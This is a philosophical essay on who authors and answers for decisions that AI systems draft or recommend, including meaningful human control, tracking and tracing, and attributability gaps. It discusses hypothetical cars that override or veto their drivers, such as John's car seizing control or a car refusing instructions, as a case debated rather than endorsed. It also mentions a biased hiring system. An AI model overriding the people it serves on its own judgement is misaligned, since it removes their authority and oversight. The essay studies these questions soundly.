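# Human judgement, authorship and control when AI drafts and decides

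## What it means to author a decision, control it and answer for it

A computer system may assess a case, recommend an outcome or draft a text, which a person then approves under their own name. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether that person has still exercised judgement, whether the decision is theirs, and who must answer for it. Medicine, recruitment and the law already rely on decision-support systems, which inform or recommend while a person formally makes the decision (Zeiser 2024, *Owning Decisions*). Philosophers developed much of the vocabulary for discussing these systems before computers existed, to explain when people are responsible for their own acts and when one person's words bind another.

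In an invented case, a woman applies for a disability benefit. Her file holds her doctor's reports, which stop eight months before the application, and a long statement from her sister about what the woman can no longer do. A model assesses the file, recommends refusal and drafts a letter giving the lack of recent medical evidence as the main reason. A benefits officer, who has the power to decide either way, reads the letter, sees no mistake in it and signs.

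### Whose decision, whose reasons, whose fault

It is hard to say whose decision the refusal was. The officer had the power to refuse and used it, but never made the judgement behind the refusal, that a gap in the medical reports counts for more than a relative's testimony. A designer may have made that judgement, or the model may have reproduced a pattern in old decisions without anyone ever having made it as such. The officer can read out the reasons in the letter, but may have nothing to add if the applicant asks why her sister's statement weighed so little. A policy official who has never seen the file could give her a decent answer. If the refusal was wrong, the blame might fall on the officer for not opening the file, or on a manager who allowed four minutes per case.

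Gary Watson separated two of these questions in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), a reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had argued that ascribing an act to someone's "real self" gives only a superficial kind of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson replied that an act that issues from a person's values discloses something morally important about them. This is attributability, the sense of responsibility in which an act expresses a person's own values and commitments. Watson distinguished it from accountability, which means being fairly open to blame, praise or sanction. Fairness matters here because making demands on people and treating them worse when they fall short can hurt them. Someone raised in squalor, for example, may act entirely from their own bad values and still have a claim to milder blame.

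Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) argued that a complete theory of responsibility needs answerability as well as attributability and accountability. A person is answerable for an act if others can ask them for the reasons behind it and they can give those reasons. *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarises his later book as holding that judgements of attributability assess a person's character, judgements of answerability assess their judgement, and judgements of accountability assess their regard for others. A person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. Zeiser finds the same separation in everyday office life, as when a manager takes the blame for a decision that an employee made. Someone who relied on an opaque system cannot justify the outcome, yet deserves blame for carelessness.

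Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's article of the same main title, rejects his division and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for whatever reflects their evaluative judgements, because those are the things we can sensibly ask them to justify. We can't sensibly ask someone to justify their height, for example. Shoemaker's counterexample was a serial killer's mother who still cares for her son although she judges him worthless. He thought the care was deeply hers but that she had no reasons to offer for it. Smith replies that their shared history does supply reasons, but admits that such examples will not settle the matter.

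Smith's stronger objection concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder. The disorder explains much of what a sufferer does, so by Shoemaker's test it ought to be attributable to them, but people do not call a sufferer a coward for staying indoors. Smith takes accountability to be answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation. In her view, a husband who buys the wrong flowers every year and a husband who has affairs are responsible in the same sense, though the affairs are a much more serious failing.

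For Smith, whether someone is answerable depends on whether it makes sense to ask them for a justification, not on whether they can give one. An officer who cannot say why the sister's statement counted for little would still be answerable for judging the draft good enough to sign. The dispute over machine-assisted decisions is largely about whether that is the same as answering for the refusal. It is easier to follow if authorship, control and answerability are kept separate, even for a reader who agrees with Smith about what underlies them.

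### Two meanings of "author"

In "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defines an "actor" as someone who speaks or acts on another's behalf, and the "author" as the one who owns those words and acts. An agreement that an actor makes with authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person, but only within the limits of that authority. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing those limits does so at their own risk. In the benefits case, the officer is an actor and the agency is the author. The model cannot be an author, because Hobbes holds that "things inanimate cannot be authors" and so cannot authorise anyone. His examples include hospitals and bridges, which need an overseer to act in their name.

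Acting on someone else's authority does not always excuse the actor. Hobbes says that when an author commands a breach of the law of nature, and an earlier covenant obliges the actor to obey, only the author is responsible for the breach. But he writes in chapter 27, reproduced in a Pomona College handout, that when a crime injures a third person, "both the author and actor are criminals". If the refusal were unlawful, the applicant would be such a third person, and the agency's instruction to use the system would be a weak excuse for the officer.

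In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) breaks the ordinary idea of a speaker into parts. The animator is the body, or "talking machine", that produces the sounds. The author selects the sentiments and the words. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them, usually in a role such as officer or committee member. Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, illustrates the scheme with a press secretary who speaks, a speech writer who wrote the words and a head of state who is responsible for them.

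Hobbes's author is therefore Goffman's principal, and two people who argue about whether the officer is "the author" of the letter may only be using the word differently. In Goffman's terms, the model is the letter's author, because it selected the sentiments as well as the words, and the officer, acting for the agency, is the principal. Politicians have long committed themselves to sentences that other people wrote. But a head of state has usually settled the position and left only the phrasing to the speechwriter, while the officer receives both from the model and commits to them afterwards.

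A person authors a decision when it comes from their own judgement and they can answer for it. They do not have to write the text, since a judge can decide a case and let a clerk write it up. Owning the decision in Hobbes's sense is not enough, because a person can do that just by signing it.

### Guidance control

We need a theory of control to say when a decision comes from someone's own judgement in the way responsibility requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most influential theory that ties responsibility to a person's sensitivity to reasons is the one in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). Their condition for moral responsibility is guidance control, which a person has when their act comes from a process that responds to reasons and is their own.

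Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, compares two drivers who both turn right in the normal way. The first could have turned left, but the second has a hidden steering fault that would have sent the car right even if the driver had tried to turn left. The second driver lacks what Fischer calls regulative control, the power to make things go differently, but still guides the car, and Fischer thinks that guiding it is enough for responsibility. Similarly, an officer who weighs a file and decides to refuse still guides the refusal, even if, unknown to the officer, the software would have sent a refusal whatever the officer decided. An override button gives an officer regulative control, but an officer who has one may or may not have guided the decision.

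The first half of the test is responsiveness to reasons. We hold fixed the kind of process that produced the act, change the reasons, and check whether the act would change too. Fischer and Ravizza ask for moderate responsiveness, with different standards for recognising reasons (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). Receptivity has to follow an understandable pattern, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one, and it has to cover moral reasons. The standard for reactivity is much lower.

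Philosophers have used agoraphobia, a fear of going out, to test when a person is responsible for failing to act. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe someone who sees a stranger in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk, and who accepts that they ought to go but cannot. They treat the phobia as an excuse, because the process behind the person's behaviour does not respond enough to reasons the person fully recognises. Alfred Mele put a different case to Fischer and Ravizza. Fred has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding, but he would run outside if the house were on fire. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) answer that a person with a truly irresistible urge is not responsible, but that Fred is, because his process can react to some reason. They add that they would not blame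 him.

An officer could meet that low standard without doing much. One officer might see that the evidence favours the applicant and sign anyway because the queue is long, but would stop if the letter were addressed to a dead man. That officer resembles Fred, but has no phobia as an excuse. Another officer might never learn of the sister's statement because the model's summary left it out. This is a failure of receptivity, so urging the officer to be braver would not fix it.

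The second half of the test is ownership. Secret brain stimulation or hypnosis could, in principle, leave someone with a process that responds well to reasons but is not their own. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a process their own by taking responsibility for it. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this requires a person to see, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions have effects in the world and that they may face moral reactions from others because of those effects. In their example, someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin for the result and has to accept that others will hold them to account for it.

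The choice to toss a coin responds to reasons, even though the result doesn't. The person who tosses it can therefore be accountable for an outcome that nobody judged on its merits. An officer who knows how the letters are produced and signs them unread is in much the same position, accountable for the refusal but hardly its author.

Ownership is also the most contested part of the theory, because it depends on how people see themselves. An officer who sincerely believes that the system decides and that the signature is a formality has not taken responsibility for the process. Such an officer is not responsible under the theory unless an earlier choice of theirs led to this belief, which is an awkward result for an applicant looking for someone to answer her. Fischer concedes that many philosophers dislike this subjective element and says he could drop it if necessary.

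### Why a compatibilist theory suits machines

Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully explain what they do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose their theory for machine-mediated action partly because it is compatibilist. Libertarians about free will base responsibility on a special human power to escape causal influence. If they are right, nobody seems to be responsible for whatever is handed over to a machine. Sceptics think nobody is ever responsible, so on their view a careful office is no more responsible than a careless one. The older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume required only that an act come from a person's own motives without outside force, and a mindless signature meets that condition as well as a thoughtful one.

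Guidance control concerns the quality of the process that leads to an act, and parts of that process can lie outside anyone's head. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way an act comes about. Fischer and Ravizza wrote mainly about processes within a single person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea, drawing on theories of mind that count tools as parts of a person's thinking, and include the autonomous system itself in the mechanism. But once the model counts as part of the process, the process as a whole may respond to reasons very well while the officer responds to none, and one can fairly doubt that the control is still the officer's.

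### What the system does and where the person stands

How much the officer still has to judge depends on what the system provides. Zeiser distinguishes descriptive systems, which supply information, from prescriptive ones, which recommend a course of action. If a system classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor still has to choose between removing it, watching it and leaving it alone. If the system recommends removal, that recommendation already includes a trade-off between the side effects and the risk. In the benefits office, a descriptive tool would report that the latest medical evidence is eight months old, and a prescriptive one would also recommend refusing the claim.

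Drafting is a separate step beyond recommending, because a drafting system also supplies the reasons that the officer will later give as their own. A well-argued letter can make an officer look answerable even if they have weighed none of its arguments. Systems that act go furthest, because they would also send the letter. Most of the debate about a responsibility gap began with systems that act, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which, some argue, no person can fairly be held responsible.

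The same model could write the same letters under three arrangements that give people different roles. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output, as the officer does. With a human on the loop, the system runs and a person may step in; the agency could do this by posting every letter automatically unless an officer stopped it within a day. With humans out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. Being in the loop does not guarantee control, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, because the person may lack the information, the options or the psychological capacity to respond. They quote a description of the extreme case, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

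### Where the accounts part

There are different accounts of what would make the refusal a responsible human decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the whole arrangement respond to the relevant human reasons, and that its results be traceable to a person who understands it. Zeiser wants the officer to have endorsed the value judgements behind the refusal. Philosophers of hard choices hold that when the reasons make neither option better and do not make them equal, a person can settle the matter by committing to one. Writers on authorship ask what someone must contribute to a machine-drafted text before they can claim it as their own. Defenders of a right to a human decision think the applicant is owed a person's judgement, even where a machine would be at least as accurate. Their opponents reply that she is owed the best available judgement of her claim, and that the officer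 should leave the decision to the model if its judgements are better than the officer's.

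## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 account of responsible human control requires less of the person who signs a decision than the other main accounts do. Its conditions apply to the office as a whole, so a benefits refusal could meet them even if the officer who signed it barely read it. A serious argument that grew out of a dispute about weapons supports what may look like a loophole.

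### The weapons debate

Critics of weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention raised three main objections in the 2000s and 2010s. They argued that robots could not make the distinctions the laws of war require, such as telling a civilian from a combatant, and that giving a machine control over life and death was wrong however good the machine was. They also argued that when such a weapon killed the wrong people, it might be impossible to hold any soldier responsible. The campaign group Article 36 responded with the principle of meaningful human control, under which "humans not computers and their algorithms should ultimately remain in control" of lethal operations and so stay morally responsible for them.

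The phrase caught on with diplomats, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complained that it lacked a detailed theory from which to derive laws or design rules. Governments have still not agreed on binding rules. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations and gave an expert group two more years to draft an instrument, leaving its legal form open, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks run by consensus, so any country can block a deal, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

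The simplest reading of the principle is that a person must be present. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, insists that a human operator must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda thinks this is unnecessary. He argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures will use these weapons only where they behave as intended, and that commanders are clearly to blame if they use them anywhere else.

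Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept neither view as it stands. An operator who approves each attack may be able to influence only the parts of the process that matter least morally. Before using a weapon, a commander has an official duty to judge whether it can comply with the law on that particular battlefield, whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off in time. A commander who follows every procedure may still not understand the weapon well enough to make these judgements.

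It is also not enough that someone's deliberate actions made a real difference to the outcome. Such influence may be enough for strict liability, which requires only a fairly simple causal connection, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government could therefore name a responsible officer for every weapon and then find that prosecuting those officers was unfair and that the courts would not convict them.

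### Tracking

Guidance control offered a better model, because it depends on whether the process behind an act would respond to different reasons and not on how close the person is to the result. To make this test more precise for systems of people and machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge.

Nozick wanted to explain why a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. Suppose someone is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to the kitchen for coffee with Federer close to winning. Rain stops play, and the BBC fills the time with last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that he is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The belief is true and the viewer had good grounds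 for it, but the viewer did not know it. Nozick's conditions for a person to know some proposition P show what went wrong:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were not true, the person would not believe P.
4. If P were true, the person would believe P.

The viewer fails the third condition because they would have believed Federer had won even if he had lost. The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which state what would happen if something were the case. In elementary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false, so it gives no information about situations that never arose. Nozick needed a stronger connection, like the one between a thermometer's reading and the temperature of a room.

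In the military version, P is the claim that children are present at a target, and a machine is used to find out whether P is true. The system passes the test if it would register P if P were true and would not register P if P were false. Systems that use probabilities can pass, but people have to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

An image classifier shows how a system can fail these conditions while performing perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the case from a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. A model learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and then it sorts new photographs without a mistake. But most of the wolves were photographed in snow and the huskies were not, and the model is detecting the snow. If snow alone settles the label, it will behave like this:

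| Animal | Background | Model's label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Snow | Wolf | Yes |
| Husky | Grass | Husky | Yes |
| Husky | Snow | Wolf | No |
| Wolf | Grass | Husky | No |

The model will score perfectly on photographs that show only the first two combinations, however many there are. The husky in snow breaks the rule that if the animal were not a wolf, the model would not label it a wolf. The wolf on grass breaks the rule that if the animal were a wolf, the model would label it a wolf. Exposing the fault requires changing either the animal or the background while keeping the other the same.

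Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons as well as register the facts. A weapon that detected children perfectly but fired anyway would register their presence without responding to its commander's reason for holding fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Its behaviour would have to change if those reasons changed.

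A system that fails this test may still be efficient and even serve good ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare such a system to a person under the influence of a powerful drug, whose mind causes their behaviour without rationally controlling it. Engineers can improve tracking by changing the machine's surroundings, without making the machine more intelligent. For example, an automated car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may be under adequate control on a road where no cyclist can get in its way.

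### Tracing

The second condition, tracing, concerns the people. Theorists of responsibility already used the idea for cases in which someone was unable to act responsibly when the harm occurred. A drunk driver may have been incapable of driving properly by the time of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink, knowing that they would drive. Responsibility can also trace back to someone else, such as a person who secretly drugged the driver's tea.

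With complex machines, there are more people to consider. Modern airliners carry a collision avoidance system that can steer them out of danger, and pilots normally defer to it when there are only seconds to act. They can override it, and sometimes should, for example when the other aircraft's pilot has plainly overridden the system on that aircraft. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to. A pilot who could have checked but didn't, and then can't prevent a collision, may be responsible because of that failure to check.

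No pilot can inspect everything, so pilots rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed to do their job, responsibility may trace back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make the user's check impossible or unduly difficult. Tracing is therefore partly a requirement on how people build and organise a system long before anything goes wrong.

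Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's formal condition requires at least one person, in the design or use of the system, to meet two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Everyone has acted in good faith, but no one person meets both requirements, and the two philosophers conclude that there is a responsibility gap.

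It is less clear how much understanding the condition requires. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether someone needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it usually behaves. He thinks the vagueness is deliberate, because the answer should vary with the setting. That is sensible for engineers, but it also lets an organisation claim to have met the condition after a one-hour training course.

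### Other people's reasons, and bad ones

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a system can be under meaningful human control without tracking its operator's reasons, if it tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers. Their account is meant for systems that many people build and run. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts the account to scientific research, notes that control exists as long as some of those people meet the conditions.

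This is often what we want. An automated car should obey traffic law even if its driver interprets that law eccentrically. But it also means that a system can be under "human control" without any particular human controlling it, and somebody has to decide whose reasons are relevant. Two people could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is under control, because they disagree about the values it ought to follow.

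Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also conclude that a system under meaningful human control can do terrible things. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it anyway to gain an advantage. They hold that this attack satisfies both conditions for control, because the weapon does what the commander wants, the commander understands it, and everyone knows whom to prosecute. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. If the point of control is to keep someone responsible, they had to accept this conclusion, because denying that the commander had control would weaken the case for a conviction.

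### Proximal and distal reasons

If many people's reasons can count, engineers need some way to sort them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, place reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what a system does. When a car turns right because its driver intends to leave the motorway, that intention is a proximal reason. The driver's plan to go home and get to bed early, and the hope of doing well at work the next day, are more distal. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and further away in time, and they work through the proximal ones. The norms and values of a society are more distal still, and they influence the car through law and road design.

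They use the scale to analyse a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla in "autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The company said that the driver had not been monitoring the car properly. Judged by proximal reasons alone, the car was under control, because it would have stopped if the driver had braked in time. But the driver also intended to arrive alive, and the car did not respond adequately to that intention, because it failed to detect the lorry and was not built to detect that the driver was in no position to step in. A better-designed car might have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when the driver did not respond to its warnings.

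Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. This is their most useful result, because it counters the tendency to measure control by how much a person does. They illustrate it with an algorithm that responds to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one.

In one story, Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog. The car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck. It then swerves, because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to drive straight on. John later reaches the same wreck and wants to drive past, although he knows he ought to help. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help.

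By the tracking condition, John's car may well be under more human control than an ordinary one, but John himself has less control over it because society's reasons take priority over his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not advocating such cars and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track. They also acknowledge that a different algorithm could favour the driver. The scale can show that two reasons conflict, but a reason should not take priority merely because it is more distal.

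Engineers have since tried to make tracking and tracing easier to design for and measure. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a model for automated driving that scores how much control each person connected with a vehicle can exert over it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) cites four "actionable properties" proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. One is an explicit limit on the morally sensitive situations in which a system may operate. Kozlovski treats this limit as a way to keep the system from considering certain reasons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a study that applied the tracking and tracing conditions in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driving features and found gaps between how users expected the cars to behave and what the cars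 did.

### Good reasons and actual reasons

This leaves open what a "reason" is. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons someone acts on. Alida's motivating reason for taking an umbrella to work is that she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take it. Veluwenkamp notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, like several other writers, describe what a system should track in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

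He thinks this is a mistake, and he argues from the theory that the account borrowed. A drug addict with an irresistible craving has motivating reasons and acts on them reliably. Fischer and Ravizza deny that the addict is in control because the addict cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. Guidance control must therefore concern normative reasons, and so must meaningful human control if it gets its plausibility from guidance control. The same point applies to AI systems that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports the view that an AI agent is not under meaningful control if it responds only to its user's motivating reasons.

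Veluwenkamp's reading has an awkward consequence when a commander knowingly launches an unlawful attack. The weapon responds to the commander's actual reasons, but there may be no good reason for the attack. If tracking means tracking normative reasons, the weapon then fails the tracking condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can no longer say that the attack was under meaningful human control. They could still trace the attack to the commander, who would be no less guilty.

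Veluwenkamp goes on to argue that the normative reading conflicts with a large family of moral theories. A reason is agent-relative if it essentially refers to the person who has it. If I ought to visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, the reason is mine in a way that it is not yours. If I ought to visit her because the visit would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce as much happiness would have an equally strong one. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are of this second kind. His argument has three premises:

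1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.

The account is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral. The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Defenders of the account say that we can learn who controls a system by finding out whose reasons it tracks. But if utilitarianism is true, a good reason for the car to brake is equally a reason for the driver, the designer and the regulator. No set of reasons belongs to the driver alone, so we cannot identify the driver as the one in control by finding out whose reasons the car tracks.

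Veluwenkamp gives defenders three options. They could reject agent-neutral ethics, but that would be a large commitment for a design framework. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but then they could no longer rely on Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could assign responsibility through tracing alone, which is the option he prefers. It is also the most convincing, because tracing already requires an identifiable person, and tracking would still be important for establishing whether the system responds to the right things.

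Kozlovski doubts that a system should track only normative reasons, because a system that responded only to good reasons would act as its user's guardian. If someone tells an automated car to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge, it seems right for the car to refuse. But if a gambling addict asks to go to a casino, intending to gamble away their child's college fund, it is not obvious that the car should be able to veto the trip, even though the decision is terrible.

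Veluwenkamp could answer that people's authority over their own lives is itself a normative reason, so the car has a good reason to obey a bad instruction. The college fund makes this answer harder to accept, because the child has a stake in the money. And if only the gambler has the authority to make this mistake, the reason again looks agent-relative, and a strict utilitarian cannot accept agent-relative reasons. Kozlovski's example does not refute the normative reading, but anyone who adopts that reading needs a theory of when people are entitled to be wrong. Kozlovski also objects that good reasons often fail to settle a choice.

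### One phrase, several purposes

Robbins (2023) and Davidovic (2023) object to the term "meaningful human control" because people use it with many meanings and for many purposes. Calvert's survey gives their objection some support. In robot-assisted surgery, the machine usually copies a surgeon's movements under the surgeon's direct supervision. Researchers on automated driving also use the term for control that regulators and vehicle designers exert from a distance. In the military debate, Amoroso and Tamburrini want a human to act as a fail-safe, be accountable and exercise moral agency.

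The fail-safe, the person who makes the moral judgement and the person who is accountable need not be the same. A technician with a stop button can be an excellent fail-safe without having made any moral judgement about the attack. A general can be accountable for a weapon that nobody can stop. A government that promises "meaningful human control" without saying which of these roles it means can keep its promise by providing whichever is easiest.

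The complaint is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who at least state their conditions. But they too want control both to reduce unacceptable risks and to keep people responsible, and these aims can conflict. In the unlawful attack, it is clear who is responsible, but the outcome is disastrous for everyone else. Anyone who wants safer systems or clearer blame would do better to name that aim and then ask how far tracking and tracing help achieve it.

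### The benefits officer

In the benefits case, many of the refusals the model learned from may have had gaps in their medical evidence, and the model may be treating these gaps as the classifier treated snow. The agency could test this by adding a recent doctor's letter that contains no new facts about the applicant's health. If the model then recommends approval, it is responding to the paperwork. The agency could also leave the gap in place and rewrite the sister's statement to say that the applicant can no longer feed herself. If the recommendation stays the same, the model is ignoring a fact that surely matters.

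Reading the draft letter cannot replace these tests. The letter gives the gap as the main reason for refusal, but the model might have recommended refusal without it. Even if an officer confirms that the letter makes sense, the process that led to the recommendation could still be responding to the wrong reasons.

The agency might reply that its rules do demand recent evidence. In that case the model is tracking a policy official's reason, and on this account it does not matter that the officer never shared it. But the rule presumably has a more distal reason behind it, to support people who cannot manage without help. If the woman plainly cannot manage, the rule conflicts with its purpose, and under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's two rules the refusal should not go out. Someone has to notice the conflict first. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that this need not be left to the software,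 because people are part of the system too. The officer could notice it, but only by opening the file.

Tracing could fail here as it did with the programmers and commanders. The developer may know that the model handles relatives' statements badly but regard individual decisions as the agency's business. The officer may accept that the decision is theirs but trust the model too much. The agency changes nothing by simply declaring the officer responsible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* says that a responsibility label without operational control "preserves the gap by design". A manager who allows four minutes per case makes it almost impossible for the officer to check the system as required, so much of the responsibility for an unchecked refusal traces back to the manager.

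Kozlovski discusses a similar case from Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a personnel executive, rejects a job applicant called April because an accredited system recommends it. The system gives no reasons and is biased against Black women, but Herbert justifiably believes it is unbiased. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not directly responsible for the discrimination, because he has become a messenger who can say why he followed the system but not why it rejected April. The benefits officer has a weaker excuse, because the sister's statement was in the file and nothing about the model prevented anyone from reading it.

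Suppose a policy official at the agency now runs the tests, has the model corrected so that it gives relatives' statements proper weight, learns where it still fails and accepts responsibility for its recommendations. The next refusal could then satisfy both tracking and tracing, and an applicant who wanted an explanation could ask someone competent to give one. The officer could still sign letters without reading them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have grounds to call that refusal a responsibly controlled decision, even though the officer who signed it had never formed a view of the claim.

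## Ownership of a decision through one's own value judgements

On Zeiser's account, a decision belongs to a person when it reflects value judgements that the person holds and, ideally, can explain and defend. Lenient judges make lenient decisions and careful doctors make cautious diagnoses, so we learn something about them from what they decide. An officer who signs an agency's refusal letters unread owns none of the refusals on this account, however thoroughly the agency has tested its AI model, because the officer never weighed them and they reveal very little about the officer.

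### Susan's shortlist

Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter for a large company who has many applications and one job to fill. She tries to hire for gender balance and diversity, but sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes signs of a good work ethic and is wary of workaholics. If she went through every application herself, her choice would express all of these preferences.

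She is short of time, so she uses a system that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends the promising ones. She has a good general idea of how it works, but she can't tell exactly how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how it treats a stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendation, her choice of employee will depend partly on weights she has never accepted. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, which occurs when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and the decision-maker has not endorsed them.

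The weights alone can decide who ranks first, as an invented example shows. Ana scores 9 out of 10 for experience and 5 for specialist skills, while Ben scores 5 and 8. If experience counts for 60% of the total and skills for 40%, Ana wins by 7.4 to 6.2. If the weights are swapped, Ben wins by 6.8 to 6.6. Both rankings use accurate scores, so Susan could check every score and find no mistake. This is why Zeiser doesn't treat Susan's problem as simply one of trusting a tool too much and missing its errors.

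Even if the hidden weights happened to match Susan's own, Zeiser thinks the decision would not be hers, because she would still have no insight into what the system treats as valuable. If Susan's values changed overnight, the ranking would stay the same and she would follow it just as readily, so her values would make no difference to her choice. It would be different if she had read the applications first, picked Ana and then found that the system had picked Ana too.

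Zeiser's requirement is stricter than the idea that inspired it, which comes from Zheng's work on implicit bias. Zheng held that we can clearly attribute biased behaviour only to people who would endorse their bias if they became aware of it. By that test, Susan might own a choice based on matching weights, since she would approve of them if she saw them. Zeiser requires her to have actually seen them. That seems right for someone who has to defend the choice to a rejected candidate, because she can't cite weights she has never seen.

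It can even be hard to say when Susan made her decision. According to Zeiser, Crompton (2021) points out that decision support makes it difficult to identify purely human "decision-points". Suppose 300 people apply and Susan reads only the ten applications at the top of the ranking. She picks one of the ten, but nobody decides individually against any of the other 290. If she understood and endorsed the ranking's weights, those rejections could still reflect her judgement, but otherwise her judgement covers at most the ten people whose applications she read.

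### Three ways to close the gap

Susan's company could give her enough insight into the system to endorse or reject its values. She would need a general picture of those values when she started using it, and sometimes an explanation of a single recommendation. Common methods of explanation give only part of this. In image recognition, for example, a heat map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Zeiser quotes, object that users need to know whether it was reasonable for the model to rely on those parts.

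Systems that learn from past decisions are especially hard to endorse. Zeiser describes a neural network that predicts which treatment doctors would choose for a patient with breast cancer, so that a doctor can read the probabilities as recommendations. The doctors whose decisions went into the data presumably had reasons for them, but a doctor who uses the network learns only what colleagues tended to do with similar patients, not why they thought a treatment was good.

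OsloMet's *AI and explainability, a non-problem?* raises an objection to this remedy. Once a bank has listed the acceptable grounds for refusing a loan, it could replace the AI with a simple rule, such as refusing anyone whose debt-to-income ratio exceeds 2. If Susan could state and endorse every weight, she too might need only a spreadsheet. This would not much trouble Zeiser, who recommends systems that users can interpret from the outset where possible. The objection is stronger for tasks where nobody can write down the rule, such as judging an essay or a covering letter, because Susan can then endorse broad priorities and individual judgements but not a complete formula.

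The company could also let Susan set the weights herself. Zeiser uses Gal's distinction between algorithms that carry out a user's stated choices, those that offer a menu of preferences, and those that predict preferences from the user's data. Zeiser favours stated or selected values. If a system predicted Susan's values accurately, its agreement with her would at least not be accidental, since its recommendations would change when her values did. But she still couldn't say what the weights were, so she would struggle to defend her decision.

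### Values in plain information

The remaining remedy is a system that presupposes no values and leaves every value judgement to the user. Zeiser accepts that descriptive systems, which report facts and recommend nothing, avoid the most obvious problems, but doubts that any of them is free of values. Philosophers of science such as Rudner and Douglas have long argued that even deciding whether the evidence supports a claim usually involves value judgements.

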